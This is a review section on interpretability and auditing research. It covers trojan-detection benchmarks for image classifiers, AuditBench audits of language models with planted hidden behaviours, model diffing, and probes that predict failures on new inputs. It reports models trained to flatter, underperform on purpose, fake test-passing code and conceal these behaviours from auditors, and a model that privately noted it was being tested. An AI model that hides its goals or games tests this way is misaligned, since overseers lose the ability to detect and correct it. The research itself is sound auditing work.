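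The benchmark's website and an earlier version of the paper connect the test to new inputs more directly than the final version does. On the website, Casper and colleagues say one benefit of the benchmark is that finding a trojan requires predicting how the network will handle novel features. This is a requirement of the test, and they don't claim in either text that interpretability tools in general can't make such predictions.

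Casper and colleagues planted four trojans of each of three types in a ResNet50, a widely used network design. The network sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection.

| Type | Trigger | Example | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted anywhere in the image | Smiley emoji makes the answer "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | The whole image redrawn in a certain texture | Elephant skin makes the answer "ice cream" | 82–100% |
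| Natural feature | An everyday object in the photograph | Fork makes the answer "cicada" | 31–43% |

The researchers planted each patch or style trojan by changing about one training image in 3,000. They planted each natural feature trojan by relabelling about one in 1,500, without altering the images themselves. The network's accuracy on clean images fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

Half of the patch and style triggers worked only on one kind of picture. For example, a green star made the network classify a wallet as an orangutan. The star was supposed to affect only wallets, so the researchers also added it to other pictures without changing their labels. They included such trojans because some real failures come from an unusual combination of features that are each harmless alone.

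### Marking a trigger that is already in the picture

Casper and colleagues first tested 16 feature attribution methods, which highlight influential pixels. They made the task easy by supplying pictures that already contained a patch trigger. A good method would mark the smiley emoji and little else. They scored each method on 100 pictures and two networks by how closely its map matched the patch's location.

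For comparison, Casper and colleagues used an edge detector, which outlines whatever is in a picture. It doesn't use the network, so it has no information about which object changed the answer. They found that 15 of the 16 methods still failed to beat it consistently.

The exception was occlusion, which covers one region at a time and records how much the output changes. This suits patch trojans because covering the smiley removes the cause of the error. Occlusion is known to work poorly on very small features, very large ones and groups of features, so it might do worse on other failures. Five other methods also beat the edge detector on average, but only slightly. Attribution maps therefore contained some information about the trigger, but an engineer would have needed a picture of the trigger to extract it.

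### Constructing the trigger from scratch

In the second test, Casper and colleagues withheld the triggers and used nine feature synthesis methods, seven from earlier work and two new, to construct images that would push the network towards the trojan's wrong answer. Each method produced 100 images for each trojan, and the researchers kept the ten that scored best on the method's own measure of success.

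Four of the nine were versions of feature visualisation, which adjusts an image until it activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. Each version targeted either the neuron for the wrong answer or one further inside the network. The Fourier versions build the image from wave patterns, and the CPPN versions draw it with a small network. TABOR, an existing trojan detector, looks for a region and a pattern that together change the answer. An adversarial patch is a small image whose pixels are optimised to change the answer wherever someone pastes it.

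Robust feature-level adversaries are also patches, but an image generator produces them. The method changes the generator's internal activations instead of changing pixels directly, so the patch tends to contain recognisable objects or textures. One of the new methods retrains the generator to produce many such patches. The other, SNAFUE, uses the patches to search for natural pictures that have a similar effect inside the classifier.

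To judge the results, Casper and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people in ten separate groups of 100, one for each method and one for all the methods together. For each trojan, participants saw the synthesised images and chose which of eight possible triggers they resembled. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. These are the average shares of correct answers:

| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 trojans |
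|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust feature-level adversaries | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| The same, with a retrained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Output neuron, CPPN | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Inner neurons, CPPN | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Output neuron, Fourier | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
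| Inner neurons, Fourier | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

No method reached 50% overall, and showing people the images from all the methods together was hardly better than showing them only those from the best one. But results varied widely between triggers. With the best overall method, 99% of people identified the sandwich and 98% the fork, but only 1% identified the jaguar style. For a particular trigger, a different method was often better. When the output neuron was visualised with a CPPN, 97% of people identified the smiley emoji, compared with 62% for the best overall method.

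No method did well on style triggers overall. The best result was 27%, from TABOR, which the researchers had adapted to alter the whole image for these triggers. The three leading methods did best on natural-feature triggers, even though these had the weakest effect on the network. All three tend to produce images that look like real things, which probably made forks and apples easier to recognise than wood grain.

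Casper and colleagues also replaced the people with CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text and other pictures, but it did much worse. Its lowest average score, 6%, was for the method that had helped people most, so a researcher who relied on CLIP would have chosen the wrong tool.

### Why inner neurons were less useful

The comparison between inner and output neurons is the most relevant to mechanistic interpretability. Casper and colleagues doubled the activation of one neuron at a time in the second-to-last layer, then visualised the ten neurons that most increased the score of the wrong answer. With CPPN images, this helped 24% of the time, compared with 37% for the output neuron alone. With Fourier images, neither method did better than guessing, so only the CPPN version gives evidence of a difference.

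They suggest two reasons. The network probably recognises a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, so no single neuron shows the whole trigger. Someone who looks at ten neurons will also see many features unrelated to the trojan, because a neuron that helps the network recognise real bullfrogs would raise the bullfrog score too.

The way they chose the neurons may have added to the problem. They ranked neurons by the effect of doubling each one's activation on ordinary validation pictures, nearly all of which lack the trigger. If a neuron is active only when a smiley emoji is present, its activation on a picture without one is zero, and doubling it changes nothing. Such a neuron would have come last in the ranking, even if it best explained the trojan. Although feature visualisation needs no dataset, choosing the neurons this way made the results depend on one.

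### What the trojan test covers

The results are strong evidence that common attribution methods were poor at this kind of debugging, and weaker evidence about interpretability in general. Casper and colleagues tested image classifiers and tools that mostly produce pictures. They didn't test circuits, sparse autoencoders or language models. They also caution that the benchmark used 12 trojans and multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear how much failing it counts against a tool.

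In some respects the test was easier than real debugging. Training tends to create a strong association between a trojan's trigger and its output, while the associations behind natural failures may be weaker. The researchers also told the synthesis methods which wrong category to aim for and, when a trigger worked only on wallets, started from pictures of wallets. An engineer with no suspicions would have had to search all 1,000 categories, without a list of eight possible triggers to choose from.

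SNAFUE provides some evidence from failures that nobody planted. It compares synthetic patches with 265,457 natural images by the activations they produce in the classifier, tests the 300 closest matches and keeps the ten that work best. In a ResNet18 with no trojans, it found that pasting a cat into a picture of a photocopier can make the network label the picture "printer". It also found working attacks for nine pairs of categories that earlier researchers had needed human judgement to exploit. SNAFUE can only propose features from its image collection, but it can combine them in ways that no dataset contains.

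The leading synthesis methods need the network's gradients or activations to improve their images. They use this internal access to search for an input that the engineer can then test, but they don't explain how the network computes its answer.

Casper and colleagues turned the benchmark into a competition at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They added four natural feature trojans and kept the answers secret, so entrants could not adjust a tool until it produced a trigger they already knew. Entrants set a new record on the benchmark, but helping people to identify trojans reliably was still difficult.

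### Auditing language models

Researchers have since run similar tests on language models, replacing the trojan with a hidden goal or habit. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier examples in which teams of people examined models without being told what was wrong. In the first, three of four teams found a hidden objective that Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained into a model in 2025. In the second, run later by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only talk to the models couldn't identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

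People can't repeat such an audit once they know the answer, so researchers began to use AI agents. In July 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues presented three in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. One could question a model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. In one audit, it used an interpretability tool to hypothesise that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model.

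AuditBench made larger comparisons possible. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in a particular context. For example, some models praise everything a user writes, but only if the user is from Anthropic. For each behaviour, they trained one pair of models on sample conversations and another pair on invented documents describing the behaviour.

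They then trained the models not to disclose the behaviour, because simply asking often worked. Before this step, the models trained on documents disclosed it on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9%. One model in each pair learned only from examples of suitable replies, while the other also learned from examples of replies to avoid, which made it harder to audit. Fourteen behaviours with four training recipes each gave 56 models.

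The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and the researchers gave it different extra tools to see which helped. It ended each audit with ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set.

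### Tools that look inside and tools that don't

With chat alone, the agent found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of audits. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none of them looks at the model's internals. Each changes how the auditor samples text:

- prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's reply
- user sampling, in which the model writes a user's message instead of a reply
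- text completion, in which the model continues plain text without any chat format

These tools helped only when a second language model supplied a varied set of prompts and returned all the results at once. When the agent had to use them by itself, its success rate stayed at about 35%. In two thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it.

The tools that examine a model's internals gave mixed results. They included sparse autoencoders and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, which were trained on documents and then only on suitable replies. They made almost no difference to the success rate on the corresponding models trained on conversations. On the models with the stronger training against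 disclosure, they lowered success by an average of 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

The best external tools also had limits. Assisted text completion succeeded on 82.6–86.6% of audits of models trained on documents, perhaps because it led the models to reproduce similar documents. Its overall success rate of 58.0% implies a rate of only about 31% on models trained on conversations. On the models that were hardest to audit, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger training against disclosure, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

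One model's scepticism of AI regulation, which it showed when discussing specific legislation, helps to explain the pattern. In the easiest group, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 audits with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles. Assisted prefilling and text completion did about as well as the oracles, with 15 each. With the autoencoder, the agent found features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led it to ask about AI policy.

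Internal tools didn't help with the model that praised Anthropic's researchers. Assisted user sampling, in which the model writes users' messages, revealed the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 audits of the one trained on conversations. Some of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then said it worked at Anthropic in its own messages and noticed that the model responded differently.

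Casper and colleagues' argument about datasets is a likely explanation. The sparse autoencoder and the activation oracles were applied to activations from 50 generic prompts. If no user in those prompts mentions Anthropic, nothing in them would trigger whatever produces the excessive praise. The regulation model differed because its training had apparently left traces that showed up on generic prompts. User sampling, like feature synthesis, produces new inputs, so it can supply the missing trigger.

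The best external tools came with a model that wrote varied prompts, while the autoencoder and the oracles were limited to a fixed set, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the benefit of examining a model's internals from the benefit of choosing good inputs. A fairer test would let an auditor read activations on the prompts that user sampling produces.

### When the evidence is there but the auditor misses it

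An auditor can also have the right evidence and fail to use it. One planted behaviour was to write code that passes the listed tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder revealed a useful clue, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The auditing agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never checked for faked solutions.

Some tools misled the agent. One steered the models' activations in a direction associated with honesty, but the steered models often reported faults they didn't have. The agent spent its time investigating these false reports, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that researchers can't judge a tool only by whether its output contains the answer. These results also depend partly on the agent's ability, since a more capable auditor than Haiku 4.5 might make better use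 of the evidence.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Some newer methods examine what training changed instead of using generic prompts. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original. They studied models with hidden triggers, models in which narrow training had caused broad misbehaviour, and models that had picked up traits through hidden signals in their training data. They used these comparisons to build auditing methods that search the parameters directly for the trained behaviour.

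Of these audits, this one comes closest to Olah's original plan. A trigger leaves a mark in the parameters even if nobody has a prompt that contains it. Interpreting the mark is still a separate problem, since Shone and Dunlap chose neurons partly by looking at the passages that activate them most.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) describes another way to use the parameters, along with an external method. For each table of parameters, let ΔW be the retrained values minus the original ones. Any such table can be written as a sum of simple patterns,

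ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

with the largest first. Each vector v picks out a direction in the input to that part of the network, the matching u gives the direction it writes to the output, and σ gives the strength. The method keeps only the first pattern, on the theory that the planted behaviour is concentrated there and the rest is mostly incidental. The external method compares the two models' scores for each possible next token and exaggerates the differences. If training raised a token's probability from 0.01% to 0.5%, ordinary sampling would still rarely produce it, but the fiftyfold increase would stand out.

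Both approaches work best when an earlier model without the behaviour is available and the later training changed little else. AuditBench is favourable in this respect because Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour with an update limited to 64 of these patterns per table. They acknowledge that behaviours planted by such narrow training may leave clearer traces than those that develop gradually. If a new model acquired an unwanted behaviour during its main training, auditors would have no clean version to compare it with.

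### What the auditors knew

All these auditors had help that someone inspecting a new model would lack. Casper and colleagues' synthesis methods were given the model's wrong answer and had to find the trigger that caused it. The AuditBench agent had to find both, but it was told that the model had a planted behaviour, and it could make ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues also refined their tools on 12 of the 56 models, covering six of the 14 behaviours.

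Weak evidence of a fault deserves more trust when the auditor already knows the model has one. Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report one in a normal model. If few new models have such a behaviour, false alarms could easily outnumber correct reports, as they can when a judge looks for rare neuron activations. An auditor who can test each suspicion by prompting the model could rule out many false alarms, which is another reason to look for an input that triggers the failure.

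When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, nobody had planted a flaw for the audit to find. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool used in that audit. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. The researchers train the two copies together, so the description has to contain enough information to rebuild the activation. In tests on a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than agents using comparison methods, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

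In the Opus 4.6 audit, the tool's descriptions of the model's activations indicated that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test without writing this in its output. The researchers supported their findings with other methods, such as varying the prompts. However, the tool only describes activations on prompts that someone has already run, so it could reveal a hidden reaction to an auditor's prompt but not a trigger that none of the prompts contained.

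## Which internal signals predict behaviour on new inputs

The auditors in these tests had to find an input that would make a model misbehave. Developers often face the easier problem of predicting whether a model will respond correctly to a given new input. Several groups have tried to predict this from the model's internals, and some have done better than they could from its output alone.

### Why a mechanism might carry over

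Psychologists use a task with two pairs of objects to test whether children and animals can compare relations. The correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one pair matches. For example, two diamonds and two smiling faces call for "yes", but if one of the faces is frowning, the answer is "no". One algorithm for this first computes B₁, whether the first two objects are the same, and B₂, whether the second two are, then answers "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

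In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) consider a child who uses this algorithm on shapes and faces and then sees arrows for the first time, one pointing up and one down. Nothing in the algorithm is specific to faces. If the arrows set B₂ to "different", the last step works as before and gives the right answer. In general, if the answer depends on the input x only through an intermediate variable V, it can be written as g(V(x)). Someone who knows g then needs only the value of V on a new input to predict the answer.

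This can fail if the network gives V the wrong value, for example by not registering that the arrows differ. It can also fail if the network reaches its answer without using V, as some of the parentheses models apparently did when they used the first-symbol shortcut only on new strings. Geiger and colleagues accept that an algorithm is a guide to behaviour on new inputs only if the system can fit those inputs into it. Experiments on shapes and faces don't show that the network can do this with arrows, just as finding a circuit with one template doesn't show that it works with another.

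How researchers match the algorithm to the network also matters. Geiger and colleagues discuss a 2025 theorem by Sutter and colleagues, which implies that under fairly mild conditions researchers can match a network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. But the translation from activations to the algorithm's variables may have to be extremely complicated, and there is little reason to expect such a contrived match to hold for new inputs. Most researchers therefore allow only linear translations, in which a variable corresponds to certain directions in the activations. Geiger and colleagues think a match is more likely to hold for new inputs if it suits how the network works, but they expect the right restriction on translations to differ between systems.

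### Two ways to check a known variable

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) turns this argument into two methods for predicting whether a model's answer is right. The experiments mainly use Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on tasks for which earlier researchers had proposed at least part of an algorithm. For multiple-choice questions, V is the position of the chosen option, from first to fourth. The model appears to select a position and then output the label at that position.

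To locate V, they searched for directions in the residual stream that carry it. Let r₁ and r₂ be the activations at the same place on two different questions, and let the rows of Q be the directions. The patched activations are

r = (I − QᵀQ) r₁ + QᵀQ r₂

The first term keeps everything from the first question except V, and the second term adds V from the other question. Training adjusts Q until these swaps change the model's answers as the algorithm predicts. For multiple-choice questions, the best place was layer 17, at the last token of the prompt.

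One of the questions asks for the value of (1 + i)¹⁰ and offers 1, i, 32 and 32i, normally labelled A to D. In a shifted version, the labels are Alfa, Bravo, Charlie and Delta. Suppose the model answers "Delta". The method that Huang and colleagues call counterfactual simulation tests this answer in four steps:

1. Save the activations that carry V on the shifted question. Since the model answered "Delta", they should represent "fourth".
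2. Choose k ordinary questions, labelled A to D, that the model answers correctly.
3. Rerun the model on each of these with the saved activations in place of its own.
4. Count how often it now answers "D", whatever it answered before.

The score is the share of reruns that come out as the algorithm predicts,

s(x) = (1/k) Σ 1[yᵢ = yᵢ*]

where yᵢ is the model's answer in the i-th rerun, yᵢ* is the predicted answer (here always "D"), and the bracket counts 1 when they agree. If the model answers "D" in 18 of 20 reruns, the score is 0.9. A low score suggests that V was in an unclear state or that "Delta" came from somewhere else, so the answer is less likely to be right.

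Value probing avoids the reruns. Huang and colleagues train a linear classifier on ordinary questions to read the position from the activations that carry V. On a new question, the score is the probability of the likeliest position:

s(x) = max P(V = v | x), over all positions v

The score is the highest of the probabilities, so 0.04, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.90 give 0.90, while 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20 give 0.30. The score takes much less computation, but a linear classifier can give a very high score to activations unlike any in its training data, because the score keeps rising with distance from the boundary between two positions.

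Neither method requires examples of the model's mistakes, which is useful when mistakes are rare. But neither can identify 32i as the right answer, so both scores could be high if the model made an arithmetic error and firmly chose "Charlie". The methods can only catch mistakes that leave V unclear or that bypass it.

In the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John", a simple program can instead get the expected value of V from the prompt by finding the repeated name. The test then shows whether the model found it too. This is a stricter check on the mechanism, but the expected value could also be used to check the model's answer directly.

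### Results on changed prompts

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on five tasks: the names task, judging whether a price falls within a range, naming the country a city is in, answering multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, and following an instruction to pretend not to know about Harry Potter. They changed each task's prompts in two ways that kept the task the same but lowered the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points.

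They compared the methods with the probability the model gave its own output and with an ordinary probe, trained on right and wrong answers to read the last token of the prompt. Each test used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a method that guessed would have an AUC of 0.5. These are the results for seven of the ten changes, with the best of four versions of output probability:

| Task and change | Output probability | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
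|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: another currency symbol | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Names: Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities: prompt in another language | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Cities: all examples from Suriname | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice: misleading fifth option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter: longer passages | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
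| Harry Potter: reworded request | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes. Value probing was much less impressive, averaging 0.75 over all ten, compared with 0.71 for the ordinary probe and 0.72 for the simplest version of output probability.

The advantage of counterfactual simulation shrinks or disappears when the prompts have changed little. The best evidence comes from the cities task, where Huang and colleagues varied the size of the change by taking the examples in the prompt from different countries. With Vietnamese examples, the model's accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%, and counterfactual simulation and output probability both scored 0.93 at predicting its errors. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%, and output probability dropped to 0.74 while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

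Counterfactual simulation also loses its advantage over output probability when researchers know little about the mechanism. On unchanged multiple-choice questions, output probability scored 0.81 and counterfactual simulation 0.79. Huang and colleagues point out that questions on law and algebra share only their format, so V captures how the model reports a choice, not how it works out the answer.

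It is also unclear how the comparison would come out for larger models. With a 13-billion-parameter model, counterfactual simulation scored 0.88 against 0.65 on unchanged prompts in the cities task. Output probability alone scored 0.90 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but Huang and colleagues didn't run counterfactual simulation on that model because the reruns would have taken too much computation.

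A signal can be unreliable even when it is read from a part of the model that helps produce the answer. When the researchers trained an ordinary right-or-wrong probe on the activations that carry V, its AUC on the price task still fell from 0.96 to 0.69 after the change of currency. They also found places in earlier layers where changing V strongly affected the answer, but the state of V was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. They think this is because the model has computed V correctly at that point even when it goes on to give a wrong answer.

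### How far a model reuses a known circuit

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, looked for a signal that doesn't require a known algorithm. A person who can work out 44 + 22 can also work out "forty-four plus twenty-two", but language models often can't. The researchers gave 13 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, 2,000 addition and subtraction problems written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words.

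To find which neurons matter, the researchers paired each problem x with a version x′ with the signs flipped, such as 44 − 22. They then scored every neuron with the kind of gradient-based estimate used in circuit searches. They measured each neuron's effect on the model's preference for its own answer to x over its own answer to x′, so they didn't have to supply the right answers. The 1% of neurons with the highest average scores on digits make up the model's numeral circuit. The researchers found a circuit for each language in the same way and used the Jaccard index to compare it with the numeral circuit.

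| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with numeral circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | | |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

The overlap is higher than the 0.005 or so expected from two random sets of 1% of the neurons, so the models reuse part of the numeral circuit even in Italian. With only 13 models, the correlations are imprecise. The rough 95% intervals are 0.34 to 0.92 for English and −0.11 to 0.81 for Italian, so we can't conclude from the study that the relationship is weaker in Italian. Most models also got almost everything wrong in Italian, which leaves less variation to predict.

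The circuit also helped to predict individual answers. For each problem, the researchers added up the scores of the neurons in the numeral circuit. Right answers had reliably higher totals than wrong ones in 12 of the 13 models for English, 11 for Spanish and 9 for Italian. Failure was easier to predict than success, because accuracy was close to zero when the total was low, but answers with a high total could still be right or wrong. We would expect this if the circuit is necessary but not sufficient for a right answer, since a model might misread "forty-four" as 54, add correctly and still be wrong.

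The reference circuit has to come from problems the model can solve. In Llama 3.1 8B, a numeral circuit built from right answers correlated with success on the word problems at 0.30 to 0.38, while one built from wrong answers correlated at −0.05 to 0.11.

The main practical alternative is entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit accounted for 11.0% of the variation in whether English answers were right, and entropy for 11.9%. Entropy accounted for much more than the circuit in Spanish (20.4% against 5.3%) and Italian (11.1% against 6.0%). The circuit still added some information in all three languages, but a developer who wanted only one signal would do at least as well with entropy, which requires no work on the model's internals. De Varda and colleagues also say they measured which neurons the formats share,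 not what those neurons compute, and have no theory of when the relationship should hold.

The margin by which a circuit favours the right answer can also predict a model's errors. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes further training that concentrates a behaviour in fewer connections. In the resulting circuit, this margin separated the original model's errors from its correct answers with a median AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.65 for an equally small circuit without this training. This is encouraging, given that the earlier circuits missed most of GPT-2 small's errors. But the margin isn't a practical warning signal, because calculating it requires the right answer, and anyone who has that could identify every error from the original model's own margin.

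### Ordinary probes on unfamiliar inputs

Ordinary probes have had mixed results on new inputs. Huang and colleagues' probe had an AUC of 0.82 on the original names task but 0.44, slightly worse than guessing, once they reworded the prompt. De Varda and colleagues trained two probes to predict errors on problems written in digits. Both scored above 0.9 on those problems, but on problems written in number words, neither explained more than the numeral circuit did. The web-agent probes also became much less accurate when the format of the action list changed.

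Other probes have worked well on new inputs. The probe that Smith and colleagues trained to detect harmful intent was almost perfect on prompts unlike its training data. A 2025 talk at the Actionable Interpretability workshop described probes that flag "high-stakes" conversations, those that might lead to significant harm. Trained only on synthetic data, these probes had an average AUC above 0.91 on varied real conversations. They performed about as well as medium-sized language models set up as monitors, using roughly a millionth of the computation.

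The successful probes detect what a text is about, while most of the failures were in predicting whether the model would make a mistake. A model probably represents harm in a similar way in many kinds of text, because it has to recognise harm in all of them. Mistakes have many causes, and a probe trained on one set of mistakes may learn the signs of only some of them. These studies didn't compare the two kinds of probe directly, so this is only a plausible explanation.

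Where the probe reads the model also matters. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) tested probes on vision transformers, which apply the same design to images. As the new images became less like those the model had learned from, the final layers lost more of their usefulness than the intermediate ones. The best place to read was just after the activation function in an intermediate MLP block when the images were very different, and just before the block when they were very similar. A developer who doesn't know what inputs to expect therefore can't be sure where to place the probe.

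### Predicting which image model will cope

Developers may also want to know which of several models to deploy, or when a deployed model has started to fail. *Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) derives a measure for each purpose from circuits in vision transformers. Dependency Depth Bias ranks models by their circuits on unlabelled images of a new kind. The Circuit Shift Score measures the distance between one model's circuits on familiar and new images, on the assumption that accuracy falls as the circuit changes. The two measures outperformed existing ones by an average of 13.4% and 34.1% respectively.

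Accuracy on familiar inputs can predict accuracy on new ones almost as well as a circuit measure does. One of the tests used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Models learned from one style and then classified another. Across the 12 pairs of styles in the supplement to *Inside-Out*, the best version of Dependency Depth Bias, the circuit measure, had an average rank correlation of 0.90 with accuracy on the new style, compared with 0.88 for accuracy on the familiar style. The circuit measure had a clearer advantage in predicting the size of the differences between models. It explained 86% of the variation in accuracy on average, while accuracy on the familiar style explained 77%.

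Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, try to rank models without any images of the new kind. They find a circuit for each class of object in each familiar style. Let Sᵢⱼ be the similarity between the circuit for class i in one style and the circuit for class j in another. With c classes, the model's score is

CAS = (1/c) Σ Sᵢᵢ − (1/(c(c − 1))) Σ Sᵢⱼ, where the second sum covers i ≠ j

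A good model should use similar circuits for dogs in photographs and dogs in paintings, and a different circuit for horses. The score is the average similarity between circuits for the same animal minus the similarity between circuits for different animals. If the two dog circuits have a similarity of 0.8, the two horse circuits 0.7, and the dog and horse circuits 0.3, the score is 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45.

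Across 48 models, this score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on an unseen style in PACS, and 0.82 and 0.79 on two larger collections. The corresponding correlations for accuracy on familiar images were 0.73, 0.68 and 0.62. This gap is much larger than the one in the *Inside-Out* supplement, so the value of examining a model's internals seems to depend on which models are being compared and how. The method also requires several familiar styles, since the correlation was only between 0.39 and 0.52 with one.

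Banerjee and colleagues prove that the ranking becomes correct as the number of styles grows, but the proof assumes that models that are more accurate on new styles have higher scores. They checked this assumption on their benchmarks but did not prove it.

Some researchers doubt that circuits are the right level for predicting behaviour on new inputs. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* argues that detailed mechanisms are often poor predictors of failure in deployment. It proposes measuring the whole system instead, much as doctors use biomarkers without fully understanding the disease.

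### Using a mechanism to mislead a model

Someone who understands a mechanism should be able to work out what would disrupt it. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. When the model continues text with a fixed line width, it has to predict where each line ends, although its input is tokens, not characters. It estimates the number of characters since the last line break, compares this with the width of earlier lines, and checks whether the next word fits. In the main example, the limit is 50 characters and the line already has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so the model predicts a line break with a probability of 0.79.

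Some of the attention heads that do the counting attend from one line break to the previous one. Gurnee and colleagues examined these heads on a wider range of text and found that the heads sometimes attended to the string "@@" instead. In records of code changes, "@@" marks places where it may make sense to restart the count, so they inserted it into the passage about aluminium, where it has no such meaning, and kept the line the same length. The heads attended to the string, and inserting it disrupted the prediction of a line break.

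To find out whether any odd string would do this, they tried 180 two-character strings in the same positions. Most had only a moderate effect, and a line break usually remained the most likely continuation. A few, mostly from computer code, had a large effect, and many of these also drew the heads' attention away from the line break.

The researchers used their knowledge of what the heads do to make this prediction about an input that the model would hardly ever see. However, they discovered the role of "@@" in text that already contained it, and they found the other disruptive strings by trying them. They knew from the mechanism where to look for a weakness, but could not list every input that would exploit it. They also chose a behaviour that the model performs very reliably, and suggest that this may be why its mechanism was so clear.

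### Proofs from the parameters

Unlike any of these predictions, a correct proof can't be wrong about the next input, as long as that input belongs to the set the proof covers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues tried to derive such proofs from models' mechanisms. They trained transformers with one layer, a single attention head and no MLP block to pick the largest of a few numbers. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output.

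One could prove how accurate such a model is by running it on every input. With 64 possible numbers in each of four positions, there are 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million. Knowing the mechanism allows a shorter proof. For each possible pair of largest and next-largest numbers, one could use the parameters to calculate the least attention the largest number could get, and check that the model would still output it. There are at most 64 × 64, or 4,096, such pairs.

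The guarantee is weaker, however, because the calculation must account for every small irregularity in the parameters that the explanation leaves out. These irregularities may mostly cancel out when the model runs, but a worst-case proof generally has to allow for them adding up. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 models and identified this build-up of unexplained errors as a key obstacle. They also found that shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of the mechanism, and that a more faithful understanding gave tighter guarantees.

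Wilson Wu and colleagues extended the approach to networks with one hidden layer in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024). The networks learned to combine elements of a mathematical group, an operation that generalises adding numbers on a clock face. Checking the proof took 30% as long as running the network on every input, and the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

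Even a guarantee of 95% accuracy doesn't identify which inputs the network will get wrong. A proof also requires an exact definition of a right answer, which is easy to give when the task is finding the largest of four numbers and very hard when it is writing a helpful reply. Researchers can give weaker guarantees for larger networks. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers guarantees that a circuit in an image classifier is stable, but not about how often the classifier is right. On most kinds of shifted images, its circuits changed less than ordinary ones when researchers searched for them again.

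The networks in both sets of performance proofs are far smaller than GPT-2 small. De Varda and colleagues studied models with up to 32 billion parameters. They eventually want to move from statistical prediction to formal guarantees, but say they are "admittedly far from that point".
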